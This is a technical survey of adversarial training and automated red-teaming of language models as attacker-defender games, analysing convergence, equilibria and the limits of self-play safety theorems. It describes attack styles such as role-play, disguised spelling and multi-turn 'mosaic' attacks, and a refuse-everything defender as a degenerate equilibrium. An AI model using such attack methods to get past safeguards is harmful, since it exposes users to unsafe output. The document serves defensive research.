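# Convergence of adversarial training and red-teaming in non-monotone games

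## How adversarial training and red-teaming become games

Adversarial training tries to make a machine-learning model robust by searching for inputs on which it fails, then training it to stop failing on them. Automated red-teaming applies the search step to language models, usually with a second language model doing the search. When search and training run together, progress in one changes the problem the other has to solve. This makes the process a two-player game between an attacker, which searches for failures, and a defender, the model being trained.

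Models of this kind learn by following gradients, but two models that each follow their own gradient may not converge. Classical proofs of convergence rely on a property called monotonicity, which games between neural networks generally lack.

### The two games

Take an image classifier with parameters x. Its loss L(x; u, c) is large when its output for the image u disagrees with the correct label c. The attacker may add to each image a perturbation y that changes no pixel by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as

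minimise over x: the average over examples (u, c) of [ max over allowed y of L(x; u + y, c) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If some x brings the whole expression close to zero, no allowed perturbation fools the classifier on those examples, whatever method an attacker uses. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. They started from a random perturbation, moved each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, clipped the result back to the allowed range and repeated. Then they took an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. When they restarted the search 100,000 times around single images, they found many separate local maxima with very similar losses. This is encouraging, but they conceded that the search could have missed an isolated maximum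 with a much higher loss.

In the language-model version, an attacker with parameters y writes a prompt p, a defender with parameters x writes an answer r, and a third model, the judge, gives the pair a harm score h(p, r). Both models sample their text at random, so the quantity at stake is an average:

f(x, y) = E[ h(p, r) ], with p drawn from the attacker and r from the defender's answers to p.

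The defender tries to lower f and the attacker tries to raise it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this game with the sign reversed, so the defender maximises a safety score. The game is zero-sum, since whatever one player gains the other loses.

Practical training is rarely purely zero-sum. A defender rewarded only for avoiding harm can refuse every request, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests, and the attacker for coherent prompts that stay on their assigned objective. The two rewards no longer sum to zero, which makes the game general-sum. If a bonus depends only on one player's parameters, it can be absorbed into f without changing the other player's gradient, so the gradients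 are still those of a zero-sum game. This is no longer true when a bonus depends on both players, as it does in a conversation of several turns, where the attacker's later prompts respond to the defender's answers and the score for those prompts therefore depends on the defender too.

Both groups also use a KL penalty, which discourages a language model from moving its output distribution away from that of a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over texts the model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for the text to the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. The penalty matters for convergence because it pulls a player towards a point that does not move.

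### How discrete text yields a gradient

Pixels can change by small amounts. Prompts cannot: there is no text halfway between two prompts, so the attacker has no gradient to follow in the space of texts. The parameters are continuous, however, and the probability q(t) that a model gives to each text t varies smoothly with them. If s(t) is the score of text t, the average score is the sum of q(t)s(t) over all texts, and differentiating it affects only the probabilities. Since the gradient of q equals q times the gradient of log q,

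gradient of E[ s(t) ] = E[ s(t) × gradient of log q(t) ].

In practice, a player samples some texts, has them scored, and adjusts its parameters to make the high-scoring ones more probable. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) explains that the identity holds even if the score changes discontinuously from one text to the next. A player can therefore treat a judge model as a black box. However, the estimate is noisy because it uses the score's value and ignores its slope.

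In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) studied two players who both learn this way. Each player has continuous parameters and discrete actions, and estimates its gradient from its own experience. The objective is neither convex in one player's parameters nor concave in the other's, even when the parameters are the action probabilities. In language-model training, the algorithm that Bullwinkel and colleagues use also rescales scores within each group of samples and clips large updates, so its steps only approximate the gradient of f.

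### The gradient field and monotonicity

Write z = (x, y) for the two players' parameters together. The gradient field is

F(z) = (gradient of f in x, minus gradient of f in y),

and both players step against it. (In a general-sum game, each block of F holds the gradient of that player's own loss.) The simplest method is gradient descent-ascent, or GDA. In its simultaneous form both players compute their gradients at the current point and move together, so that with step size η

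z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)).

In the alternating form, the defender moves first, and the attacker computes its gradient after seeing the defender's new parameters. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, give a game in which whether the attacker sees those new parameters first determines whether the parameters stay bounded. Players may also use different step sizes, and the timescale ratio is the attacker's step size divided by the defender's. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate in blocks, freezing one model while the other takes several updates.

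Almost every theorem about these methods assumes smoothness, meaning there is a constant ℓ such that moving the parameters by a distance d changes each player's gradient by at most ℓ times d. Without some limit like this, a gradient measured at one point couldn't be used to predict the gradient at the next.

When a single learner minimises a loss, the value of the loss measures progress. Jeong and Otsuka (2026) point out in *Breaking the Stochasticity Barrier* that f cannot measure progress in a game, because the attacker is trying to raise it, and that F need not be the gradient of any one function. Following F can mean circling a solution instead of approaching it.

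Monotonicity limits how badly this can go. F is monotone if, for every pair of points z and z′,

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0,

where the brackets denote the inner product. Its usual companion is the variational inequality, the problem of finding a point z\* such that

⟨F(z\*), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed z.

At such a point neither player can improve, to first order, by moving in any allowed direction. If there are no constraints, the condition reduces to F(z\*) = 0. Putting z′ = z\* into the definition of monotonicity gives ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0, which means that a step against F never points away from the solution. The squared distance to z\* after one GDA step is

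‖z − z\*‖² − 2η⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ + η²‖F(z)‖².

Under monotonicity, the middle term never increases the distance, but the last term, the overshoot, always does. Monotonicity alone therefore does not guarantee that GDA converges.

Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, recall that convex-concave games, those in which f is convex in x and concave in y, have monotone fields. An example is f(x, y) = x² + xy − y², where each player controls one number and F = (2x + y, 2y − x). If two points differ by a in x and b in y, the inner product of this difference with the difference in F is (2a + b)a + (2b − a)b. The terms that come from xy cancel, leaving 2a² + 2b², which is never negative.

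Now take about the smallest neural network there is, with two weights a and b in sequence. It receives the input 1 + y, where the attacker chooses y between −ε and ε, and it should output 1:

f(a, b, y) = ½(ab(1 + y) − 1)².

At y = 0, the gradients at the weights (½, ½) and (−½, −½) are (−⅜, −⅜) and (⅜, ⅜). Moving from the second point to the first changes the weights by (1, 1) and F by (−¾, −¾). The inner product of these changes is −3/2, so monotonicity fails. It fails because of a symmetry in which flipping the sign of both weights leaves the network's output unchanged. This makes (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally good solutions, and gradient descent goes to whichever is nearer. Larger networks have many such symmetries. Monotonicity also fails on the attacker's side. With a = b = 1, the loss is y²/2, which is convex where it should be concave, and the two extreme perturbations tie as the best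 attack.

### Converging, cycling and diverging

A run converges if its parameters approach one fixed point and stay near it. It cycles if they stay in a bounded region and keep returning close to earlier positions without settling. It diverges if they grow without bound. Constraints can rule out divergence in this sense, but the run may then end up at the boundary of the allowed region or keep moving inside it. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) lists cycling and divergence among the known failures of GDA without convexity and concavity.

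A convergence theorem must also specify which iterate it covers. The last iterate is the final pair of parameters, the best iterate is the best pair visited during the run, and the average iterate is the mean of all the pairs. A guarantee for one does not carry over to the others. Golowich and colleagues studied extragradient, a method that takes a trial step before each real one, on smooth convex-concave games. After T steps, the error shrinks like 1/T for the average iterate but only like 1/√T for the last iterate, and they proved that the last iterate does converge more slowly. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many steps for the average iterate and a hundred times as many for the last. According to *Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (2026), the last iterate of plain single-step methods may not converge at all and can cycle or behave chaotically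 even on monotone problems.

Developers normally deploy the last iterate or the checkpoint that scored best on some test. Averaging the weights is not a general substitute, because the proofs that support it rely on convexity, as Daskalakis and colleagues warn. For example, the two-weight network has two perfect solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Picking the best iterate avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to tell which iterate is best.

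### A condition that can replace concavity

Some guarantees survive without concavity if the attacker's problem is well behaved in another way. Let Φ(x) be the maximum of f(x, y) over y, that is, the defender's loss against the best possible attack. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, states the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition for the attacker as

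½‖gradient of f in y‖² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x, y)) for all x and y,

with a constant μ > 0. The gradient can then vanish only at a best attack, so an attacker that climbs it cannot get stuck on a lesser peak. The condition number κ = ℓ/μ measures how slow the climb may be. A step of size 1/ℓ raises f by at least ‖gradient‖²/(2ℓ), which under the PL condition is at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining gap. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy thus grows in proportion to κ, and *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-PŁ Minimax Optimization* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, no method using only gradients improves on this by more than a constant factor.

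For x² + xy − y², both μ and ℓ equal 2, so κ = 1 and the attacker reaches its best response in one step. Dong and colleagues stress that the condition is demanding, since every point where the attacker's gradient is zero must be a global optimum. The two-weight network violates it, because at a = b = 1 and y = 0 the attacker's gradient is zero but the attack is the worst possible. For deep networks, the condition is best treated as an idealisation.

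### Counting successful attacks

Experiments on language models usually report the attack success rate (ASR) rather than distances or gradients. ASR is the share of attacks, or of attack targets, for which the defender fails, and these two shares can differ greatly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison that reported an ASR of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

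Judges also introduce errors. In an example from the same paper, two systems each fail on half of all attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other. Measured rates also saturate under generous counting rules. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a target counts as broken if any of eight attacks works, and by the 24th iteration every training condition was at 100%, so the rate no longer distinguished them.

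### Why convergence matters in practice

Suppose a defender is weak against role-play prompts and against requests in disguised spelling. The attacker finds the role-play weakness, and training repairs it. The attacker then switches to disguised spelling, and training repairs that too, but the role-play weakness returns because role-play prompts have disappeared from the training data. The defender's reward rises in each phase, so the reward curve shows repeated recovery even though an old weakness has returned. A flat curve is not much better evidence of convergence, because the players' average scores can stay constant while both players keep changing. Bullwinkel and colleagues train until the reward curves converge, which is a sensible stopping rule but doesn't show whether the parameters have settled.

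A reward curve can be misleading because it measures the defender only against the attacks it currently faces. Liu and colleagues observed this in a case of overfitting rather than cycling. A defender that trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness on its own curve. But on a separate set of adversarial prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way gave harmful answers to 51%, compared with 27% for the same model trained with an attacker that adapted. Even 27% is far from the safety guarantee they prove for their idealised game, which applies only if the two players reach an equilibrium.

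## What a solution to the game is, and what it would guarantee

A convergence theorem has to specify the kind of point the players converge to, and the literature uses several kinds. The choice matters little in convex-concave games but a great deal in adversarial training, where only some of these points protect a deployed defender.

### Equilibria and minimax points

A global Nash equilibrium is a pair (x\*, y\*) for which

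f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every x and y.

The left inequality means that the attacker cannot gain by changing alone, and the right one means the same for the defender. This definition treats the players as moving simultaneously, but in adversarial training the developer fixes a classifier and the attacker then picks a perturbation to suit it. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, therefore use the global minimax point, also known as a Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point, y\* is a best attack on x\*, and x\* minimises the worst-case loss Φ(x).

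Every global Nash equilibrium is a global minimax point, since f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) ≤ Φ(x). The converse fails because, when f is continuous and the allowed sets are closed and bounded, a global minimax point always exists but a Nash equilibrium may not.

Both are NP-hard to find in general, so theorems usually concern local versions. A local Nash equilibrium satisfies the two inequalities for all x and y within some small distance of the point. At a local minimax point, no nearby attack on x\* gives a higher loss than y\*, and after any small move by the defender, the attacker can respond with an attack near y\* that brings the loss back to at least f(x\*, y\*). The distance allowed for this response must shrink to zero with the size of the defender's move.

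Second derivatives give a test for each. Write f_xx, f_xy, f_yx and f_yy for the blocks of second derivatives. Without constraints, both gradients must vanish at either kind of point. It is then enough for a local Nash equilibrium that

f_xx is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite,

so that the loss curves upward in every direction open to the defender and downward in every direction open to the attacker. For a local minimax point it is enough that

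f_yy is negative definite and f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx is positive definite.

The extra term measures how much the attacker can raise the loss by responding to the defender's move. It is never negative when f_yy is negative definite, so any point that passes the first test also passes the second. Jin and colleagues prove that every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, including those the tests cannot decide.

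Their example of the difference is f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin. If the attacker stays at y = 0, the defender can lower its loss by moving x in either direction, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the attacker's best response to x is y = 5x/2, which gives Φ(x) = 5.25x². Any move therefore leaves the defender worse off once the attacker has replied, so the origin is a local minimax point.

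A game-stationary point only needs to have zero gradients. Local minimax points qualify, but so does the origin of −x² + y², where each player is at the worst choice available to it. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) uses "local Nash equilibrium" for any point that a projected gradient step leaves in place, meaning a game-stationary point with constraints. A theorem about "local Nash" in that sense guarantees much less than one about local Nash in the sense used here.

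Without constraints, then, a local Nash equilibrium is always a local minimax point, and a local minimax point is always game-stationary. A global minimax point need not be any of these. The two-weight network from the previous section, with loss ½(ab(1 + y) − 1)² and attacks between −ε and ε, is an example. When ab is slightly above 1, the most damaging attack is y = ε, and when it is slightly below 1, it is y = −ε. The most robust choice is ab = 1, where the two attacks tie and Φ = ε²/2. But at a = b = 1 and y = ε, the gradient in each weight is ε(1 + ε), which isn't zero, because the defender could do better against that attack by lowering ab, though it would then do worse against y = −ε. Gradient steps therefore can't stop at this global minimax point, but they can stop at the same weights with y = 0, which is game-stationary even though the attack there does nothing.

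### Stationary points of the worst-case loss

One can also ignore the attacker's position and ask only whether the defender has reached a stationary point of Φ. If the best attack is unique and changes smoothly with x, the gradient of Φ is just the gradient of f in x at that attack, and the question reduces to game-stationarity with the attacker at its best. Where attacks tie, Φ has a kink and no gradient. Jin and colleagues handle this with a smoothed version known as the Moreau envelope,

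Φ_λ(x) = min over x′ of [ Φ(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2λ) ], with λ < 1/ℓ,

where ℓ is the smoothness constant of f. If the gradient of Φ_λ at x has length g, then some point within a distance λg of x is stationary for Φ up to an error of g.

They then analyse a defender that takes gradient steps against attacks that always come within e of the true maximum. Their bound on the squared gradient of the envelope shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, but only down to a floor of 4ℓe. A better attacker lowers that floor by making e smaller, but more training steps don't.

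### A game with no equilibrium point

Jin and colleagues' function f(x, y) = sin(x + y) is a simple example of a game with no Nash equilibrium. Both partial derivatives equal cos(x + y), so every game-stationary point satisfies x + y = π/2 + kπ for some integer k. The second derivatives f_xx and f_yy both equal −sin(x + y), so at these points they are both +1 or both −1. A local Nash equilibrium needs f_xx ≥ 0 and f_yy ≤ 0, so the game has no local Nash equilibrium and hence no global one.

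The min-max value still exists and equals 1. For any x the defender picks, the attacker can choose y = π/2 − x and reach a loss of 1, so Φ(x) = 1 everywhere. If the attacker had to move first, the defender could always respond with a choice that gives a loss of −1. Each player therefore wants to move second, and no pair of fixed choices satisfies both players. Every pair with x + y = π/2 is still both a global and a local minimax point, because the attacker can offset any change in x.

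The sine game does have an equilibrium if the players may randomise. If each draws its number uniformly from an interval of length 2π, the average loss is zero whatever the other does, so neither can gain by changing. The two-weight network also has no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices, but it has one in which the defender keeps ab = 1 and the attacker randomises, playing ε with probability (1 − ε)/2 and −ε otherwise. In the sine game, randomising helps the defender only if the draw is hidden from the attacker, because an attacker who sees the number can again raise the loss to 1.

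Language models sample their text, so their strategies are randomised. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation with a fixed number of turns and finitely many possible prompts and answers. Under these assumptions, the classical minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium in randomised strategies exists. However, this equilibrium is defined over all possible strategies, and a network of a given size may not be able to represent it.

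### Exploitability, and why a weak attacker hides it

Exploitability measures how far a pair is from a Nash equilibrium. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

[ Φ(x) − f(x, y) ] + [ f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y) ] = Φ(x) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

Neither bracket can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both players are best-responding. In the sine game, the sum equals 2 at every pair. At the two-weight network's misleading stationary point, it is ε²/2, although both gradients are zero.

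Computing exploitability exactly requires the best attack and the best defence, which training was supposed to find. Researchers instead use responses found by training or search. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) uses such an approximation to track 500 iterations of self-play between an intruder and the defender of a computer network. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023) reports that approximate exploitability falls to small values, and cites this as a sign that the strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

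That inference depends on how well the substitutes approximate exact best responses. A trained attacker reaches at most Φ(x), and a trained defender's loss is at least the true minimum. Both errors lower the estimate, so it is a lower bound on the true exploitability. A low value may mean that the players are near equilibrium, or that the search missed better responses.

La Malfa and colleagues' measurements indicate the size of the error. They attacked the same frozen defenders with an untrained attacker and then with one trained for the purpose, and counted the share of held-out harmful goals for which a judge model ruled that a multi-turn attack had succeeded. With the trained attacker, the rate rose from 17% to 29% for a Qwen model, from 63% to 74% for a Gemma model and from 7.5% to 17% for a DeepSeek model. The trained attacker's rates are also lower bounds, since a better attacker might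 exist.

### The safety theorem for self-play

Liu and colleagues' theorem about language models guarantees that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Here, an unsafe answer has a harm score of 1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and helpful answer can score as low as −1.

Liu and colleagues prove the theorem by contradiction:

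1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt p₀ gets an unsafe answer.
2. The attacker could switch to sending p₀ every time and achieve an average harm of 1. It cannot gain by switching at an equilibrium, so the equilibrium itself must already have an average harm of 1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which has an average harm of at most 0 against any attacker. This is an improvement, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

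The argument is valid under its assumptions. A refusal must be available and count as harmless on every prompt, and the attacker must be able to put all its probability on any single prompt. The equilibrium must be global, because switching to "always send p₀" or "always refuse" is a large change of strategy. The judge must be right about what is unsafe. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, which is not true of any language model that samples its answers.

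### When the defender answers at random

Let H(p) be the average harm of the defender's answers to prompt p. The same proof, with averages, shows that H(p) ≤ 0 for every prompt. This guarantee is weaker than safety, because helpful answers can offset unsafe ones in the average.

A small game illustrates the gap. Prompt A asks for something dangerous, and the defender's best response is to refuse, which has a harm score of 0. Prompt B is an ordinary chemistry question, to which the defender can give a helpful answer (−1), a refusal (0) or a dangerous answer (1). Suppose the attacker always sends A and the defender always refuses it, but would respond to B with the helpful answer or the dangerous one with equal probability. The attacker can't gain by switching to B, where the average harm score is also 0, and the defender can't gain by improving its answers to B, because the attacker never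 sends it. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though half of the defender's answers to B would be unsafe.

In general, if the best helpful answer scores −g, the share of unsafe answers to an unused prompt can be as high as g/(1 + g). This maximum is one half when g = 1. It is zero when g = 0, because no answer then scores better than a refusal, and the original theorem holds in full.

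But a game with g = 0 has another problem. La Malfa and colleagues prove that, when only harm counts, a defender that refuses everything is at a Nash equilibrium with any attacker that best-responds to it. The theorem then guarantees that the model is safe, but the model may be useless. Rewarding helpfulness removes this solution but brings back the averaging loophole. One way to avoid both problems is their alternative objective, which maximises worst-case helpfulness among defenders that never fail. Helpfulness can't offset harm under this objective, because harm is a constraint instead of a term in the sum.

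### Restricted players and fallible judges

In Liu and colleagues' actual training, the attacker rewrites a given seed request and earns a reward for keeping its intent. They treat such rewards as soft versions of constraints on the players, and conclude too quickly that the theorem then holds "verbatim" against every permitted attacker. One of their example constraints is that the defender must not refuse benign requests, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy in step 3. Another is that the attacker must stay capable of writing benign prompts, which may rule out sending p₀ every time in step 2. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts would repair step 3, provided it can tell them from benign ones. Step 2 is harder to repair, because if the attacker can send p₀ only part of the time, good answers to its other prompts can again offset the unsafe answer to p₀.

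The rewards must also be in the right proportion. Liu and colleagues' defender gets a reward for a harmless response and a penalty for refusing a benign request. Refusing a benign request is harmless, so it gets both, and its total reward is non-negative only if the reward for harmlessness is at least as large as the penalty.

Using one model for both roles, as they do, raises a more basic difficulty. The proof changes one player and holds the other fixed, but with shared parameters, any update to the attacker also alters the defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) keeps the two models separate and argues that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) also separates the roles, using a method called anchored bipolicy self-play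 that gives each role its own small set of trainable parameters on top of one frozen model.

The theorem is about answers that the judge scores as safe. If the judge misses a type of harm, the defender has no incentive to avoid it and the attacker has none to look for it, so an equilibrium can contain any amount of it. *Reflections and Fragments* shows that if a defender relies on an imperfect detector of unsafe situations, its probability of failure over N turns is at most N times the detector's worst-case miss rate. The worst-case rate matters more than average accuracy because an attacker can aim for the rare situation that the detector misses.

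Harm may also be invisible in any single answer. The same paper studies "mosaic" attacks, which split a dangerous request into innocuous pieces. The same piece can be worth answering in one conversation but complete an attack in another. The paper proves that a defender that sees only a fixed number of recent prompts cannot, in general, both avoid all failures and stay helpful. Any version of the safety theorem for conversations therefore has to treat the whole history as the prompt.

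### Near an equilibrium

Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so it matters how much the guarantee weakens near one. If the exploitability is δ, every prompt has an average harm of at most δ. This is because refusing everything has an average harm of at most 0, so the minimum in the formula for exploitability is at most 0, and therefore Φ(x) ≤ δ. If the defender has one fixed answer per prompt, any δ below 1 still rules out unsafe answers completely. If it samples its answers and gets no credit for helpfulness, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most δ on every prompt.

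That sounds better than it is, since an attacker can try many times. Also, δ is the true exploitability, and experiments give only a lower bound on it. The defender's harmlessness rate levelled off near 100%, which Liu and colleagues suggest means that training came close to the safe region. But that rate, like any reward curve, provides evidence about f(x, y) and little about Φ(x).

An attacker and defender can have small gradients even when their exploitability is large. For example, suppose the attacker has two prompts and a single parameter that sets the probability of sending p₀. The defender always fails on p₀ and always refuses the other prompt. If the attacker currently sends p₀ one time in a million, its gradient is about one millionth, so the pair looks stationary. But the pair's exploitability is 1, because the attacker could send p₀ every time. A local equilibrium in a network's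 parameters therefore gives no assurance about prompts that the attacker cannot make noticeably more likely with a small change to its parameters.

### What a KL penalty does to the theorem

A KL penalty on the attacker invalidates the second step of the proof. Switching to p₀ now incurs a penalty of β log(1/ρ(p₀)), where ρ(p₀) is the probability that the reference model writes p₀. The attacker benefits from switching only if this penalty is less than the gain of about 1, so ρ(p₀) must exceed e^(−1/β). Bullwinkel and colleagues set β to 0.1 for the attacker, which puts the threshold at about 1 in 22,000. Almost no specific prompt is that likely unless it is very short. With the value of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues use, the threshold is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and many more prompts exceed it. Both groups rescale rewards during training, so these figures are only indicative.

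Oddly, the conclusion can survive even though the proof does not. Paulus and colleagues, who argue that penalties on both players make the equilibrium unique when every probability can vary freely, give a formula for the penalised attacker's best response. It sends each prompt with a probability proportional to

ρ(p) × exp(average reward for p / β).

In this game the reward is H(p). Every prompt that the reference model could write keeps a positive probability. A defender with no penalty of its own therefore faces all of these prompts, and an exact best response must answer each one as well as possible. This removes the loophole created by the unused prompt B.

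However, this closes the gap only when the solution is exact. Suppose the reference model writes a particular prompt once in a trillion times, and all other prompts have an average harm of 0. With β = 0.1, the attacker sends that prompt about twice in a hundred million times. A defender that fails on it every time is still within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of optimal, a difference far too small for training to detect.

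If the defender is penalised too, the probability of an unsafe answer never reaches zero. The penalised defender's best response multiplies the reference model's odds of an unsafe answer against a refusal by e^(−1/β). This factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender setting of β = 0.05, and far smaller at Liu and colleagues' 0.01. The theorem therefore does not strictly hold, but the difference is too small to notice. The harmful answers that Liu and colleagues' trained defender still gave must have other causes, such as training that stopped short of equilibrium, errors by the judge, or prompts unlike those the attacker wrote.

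### Requiring a best answer to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses the averaging problem by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. The defender must give a best response to each prompt separately, even if the attacker never sends it, and the attacker must do as well as it can against that defender. This rules out the coin toss on prompt B, because always giving the helpful answer would be better.

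Their theorem is that if every prompt has a safe response, then every answer the defender gives with positive probability is safe. The proof takes one prompt at a time. The defender could give the answer with the lowest harm score, so if it put any probability on a worse answer, its average harm score would be higher than necessary and it would not be best-responding. Every answer it uses therefore has the lowest score available, which is at most the score of the safe response. The proof requires that a lowest score exists, which is always true for texts of limited length.

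The proof is correct, and it guarantees safety for each sampled answer, whereas Liu and colleagues' argument guarantees it only on average. It never uses the attacker's half of the equilibrium, so the conclusion would hold even if the attacker were arbitrarily bad. The theorem shows, mostly by definition, that a defender which already gives the best answer to every possible prompt gives safe answers, as long as the judge scores them correctly.

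Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn. Each prompt influences the defender in proportion to how often the attacker sends it. A prompt the attacker never sends has no influence on training, so the defender's answer to it depends on how well the network generalises from the prompts that do appear. Subgame perfection's extra requirement applies to exactly these unsent prompts, for which there is no training data.

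## Why gradient descent-ascent cycles or diverges

An equilibrium helps only if training can reach it. Gradient descent-ascent can fail to reach it even when each player controls a single number and the game has exactly one equilibrium, because each player's step changes which way the other should move.

### The game f(x, y) = xy

Suppose the defender picks x to minimize the product xy and the attacker picks y to maximize it. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). The gradient field F = (y, −x) is only just monotone, because the inner product in the definition of monotonicity is zero for every pair of points.

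With infinitely small steps, the players follow the gradient flow dz/dt = −F(z), which here is

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

The derivative of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. While y is positive, the defender lowers x. When x turns negative, the attacker starts to lower y, and when y turns negative, the defender raises x again.

Simultaneous GDA takes straight steps along the tangent to the circle, so each step lands slightly outside it. The new point (x − ηy, y + ηx) has squared distance (1 + η²)(x² + y²) from the origin, so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by only half a percent per step, but after 1,000 steps, or about 16 laps, it has grown about 145-fold. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. At η = 0.01, the same 16 laps take 10,000 steps and multiply the distance by 1.65.

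Alternating GDA behaves differently. The defender moves to x′ = x − ηy, and the attacker then moves to y′ = y + ηx′. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, found a quantity that this method keeps constant. In the signs used here it is

x² − ηxy + y².

For η < 2, the points where this quantity has a given value form an ellipse, so the run stays bounded. At η = 0.1, the largest distance from the equilibrium is about 5% more than the smallest, however long the run. Bailey and colleagues also include η = 2 in their bound, but there the points form two parallel lines and the run diverges along them.

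Alternating GDA also preserves area, because each half-step only slides points parallel to one axis. Poincaré proved that if a map preserves volume and keeps every orbit bounded, almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to itself infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence from almost every starting point.

The average iterate does converge. Since x(t+1) − x(t) = −ηy(t), the average of the first T values of y is (x(0) − x(T))/(ηT), which shrinks like 1/T because x stays bounded. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a rate of the same order for bilinear games, in which f is linear in each player's choice, provided an equilibrium lies in the interior of the allowed sets.

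The same circling occurs in a minimal generative adversarial network (GAN), where a generator network produces artificial data and a discriminator network learns to distinguish it from real data. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a GAN in which each network has one parameter. The real data all equal 0, the generator outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives a number u the score ψu. The flow keeps θ² + ψ² constant, so the discriminator's slope ψ is steepest when the generator reaches the correct output, θ = 0, and it pushes the generator past that point. Simultaneous GDA moves outward at every step size, while alternating GDA settled into stable cycles in the paper's simulations.

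### Stability near a stationary point

In other games, what happens near a game-stationary point depends on the Jacobian J of F, the matrix of its first derivatives. It is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

J = [ f_xx, f_xy ; −f_yx, −f_yy ],

S = [ f_xx, 0 ; 0, −f_yy ],  A = [ 0, f_xy ; −f_yx, 0 ],

where semicolons separate the rows. S contains each player's own curvature, and A contains the interaction between them.

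Let w be a small displacement from the stationary point. Under the flow, ½‖w‖² changes at the rate −wᵀJw, which equals −wᵀSw because wᵀAw is always zero. The interaction in A therefore rotates the players around the point without changing their distance from it, and only the curvature in S can bring them closer. F is monotone exactly when S has no negative eigenvalues anywhere. For f = xy, S is zero, so the players only rotate around the point.

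*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) calls a game with A = 0 everywhere a potential game and one with S = 0 everywhere a Hamiltonian game. In a zero-sum game, A vanishes only if neither player's gradient depends on the other's choice, so any zero-sum game with such dependence involves some rotation. Not every game is the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game, as *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) notes. Even when each player chooses a single number, this decomposition fails whenever f_xx depends on y.

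Simultaneous GDA turns the displacement w into approximately (I − ηJ)w, where I is the identity matrix. Repeated steps shrink every small displacement if each eigenvalue λ = a + ib of J satisfies |1 − ηλ| < 1. Squaring gives

(1 − ηa)² + η²b² < 1, or equivalently a > 0 and η < 2a/(a² + b²).

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derived this condition with the opposite signs. Here a measures the pull towards the point and b the speed of rotation. The step-size limit becomes severe when rotation dominates:

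| Pull a | Rotation b | Largest stable η | Steps to cut the distance tenfold, at the best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
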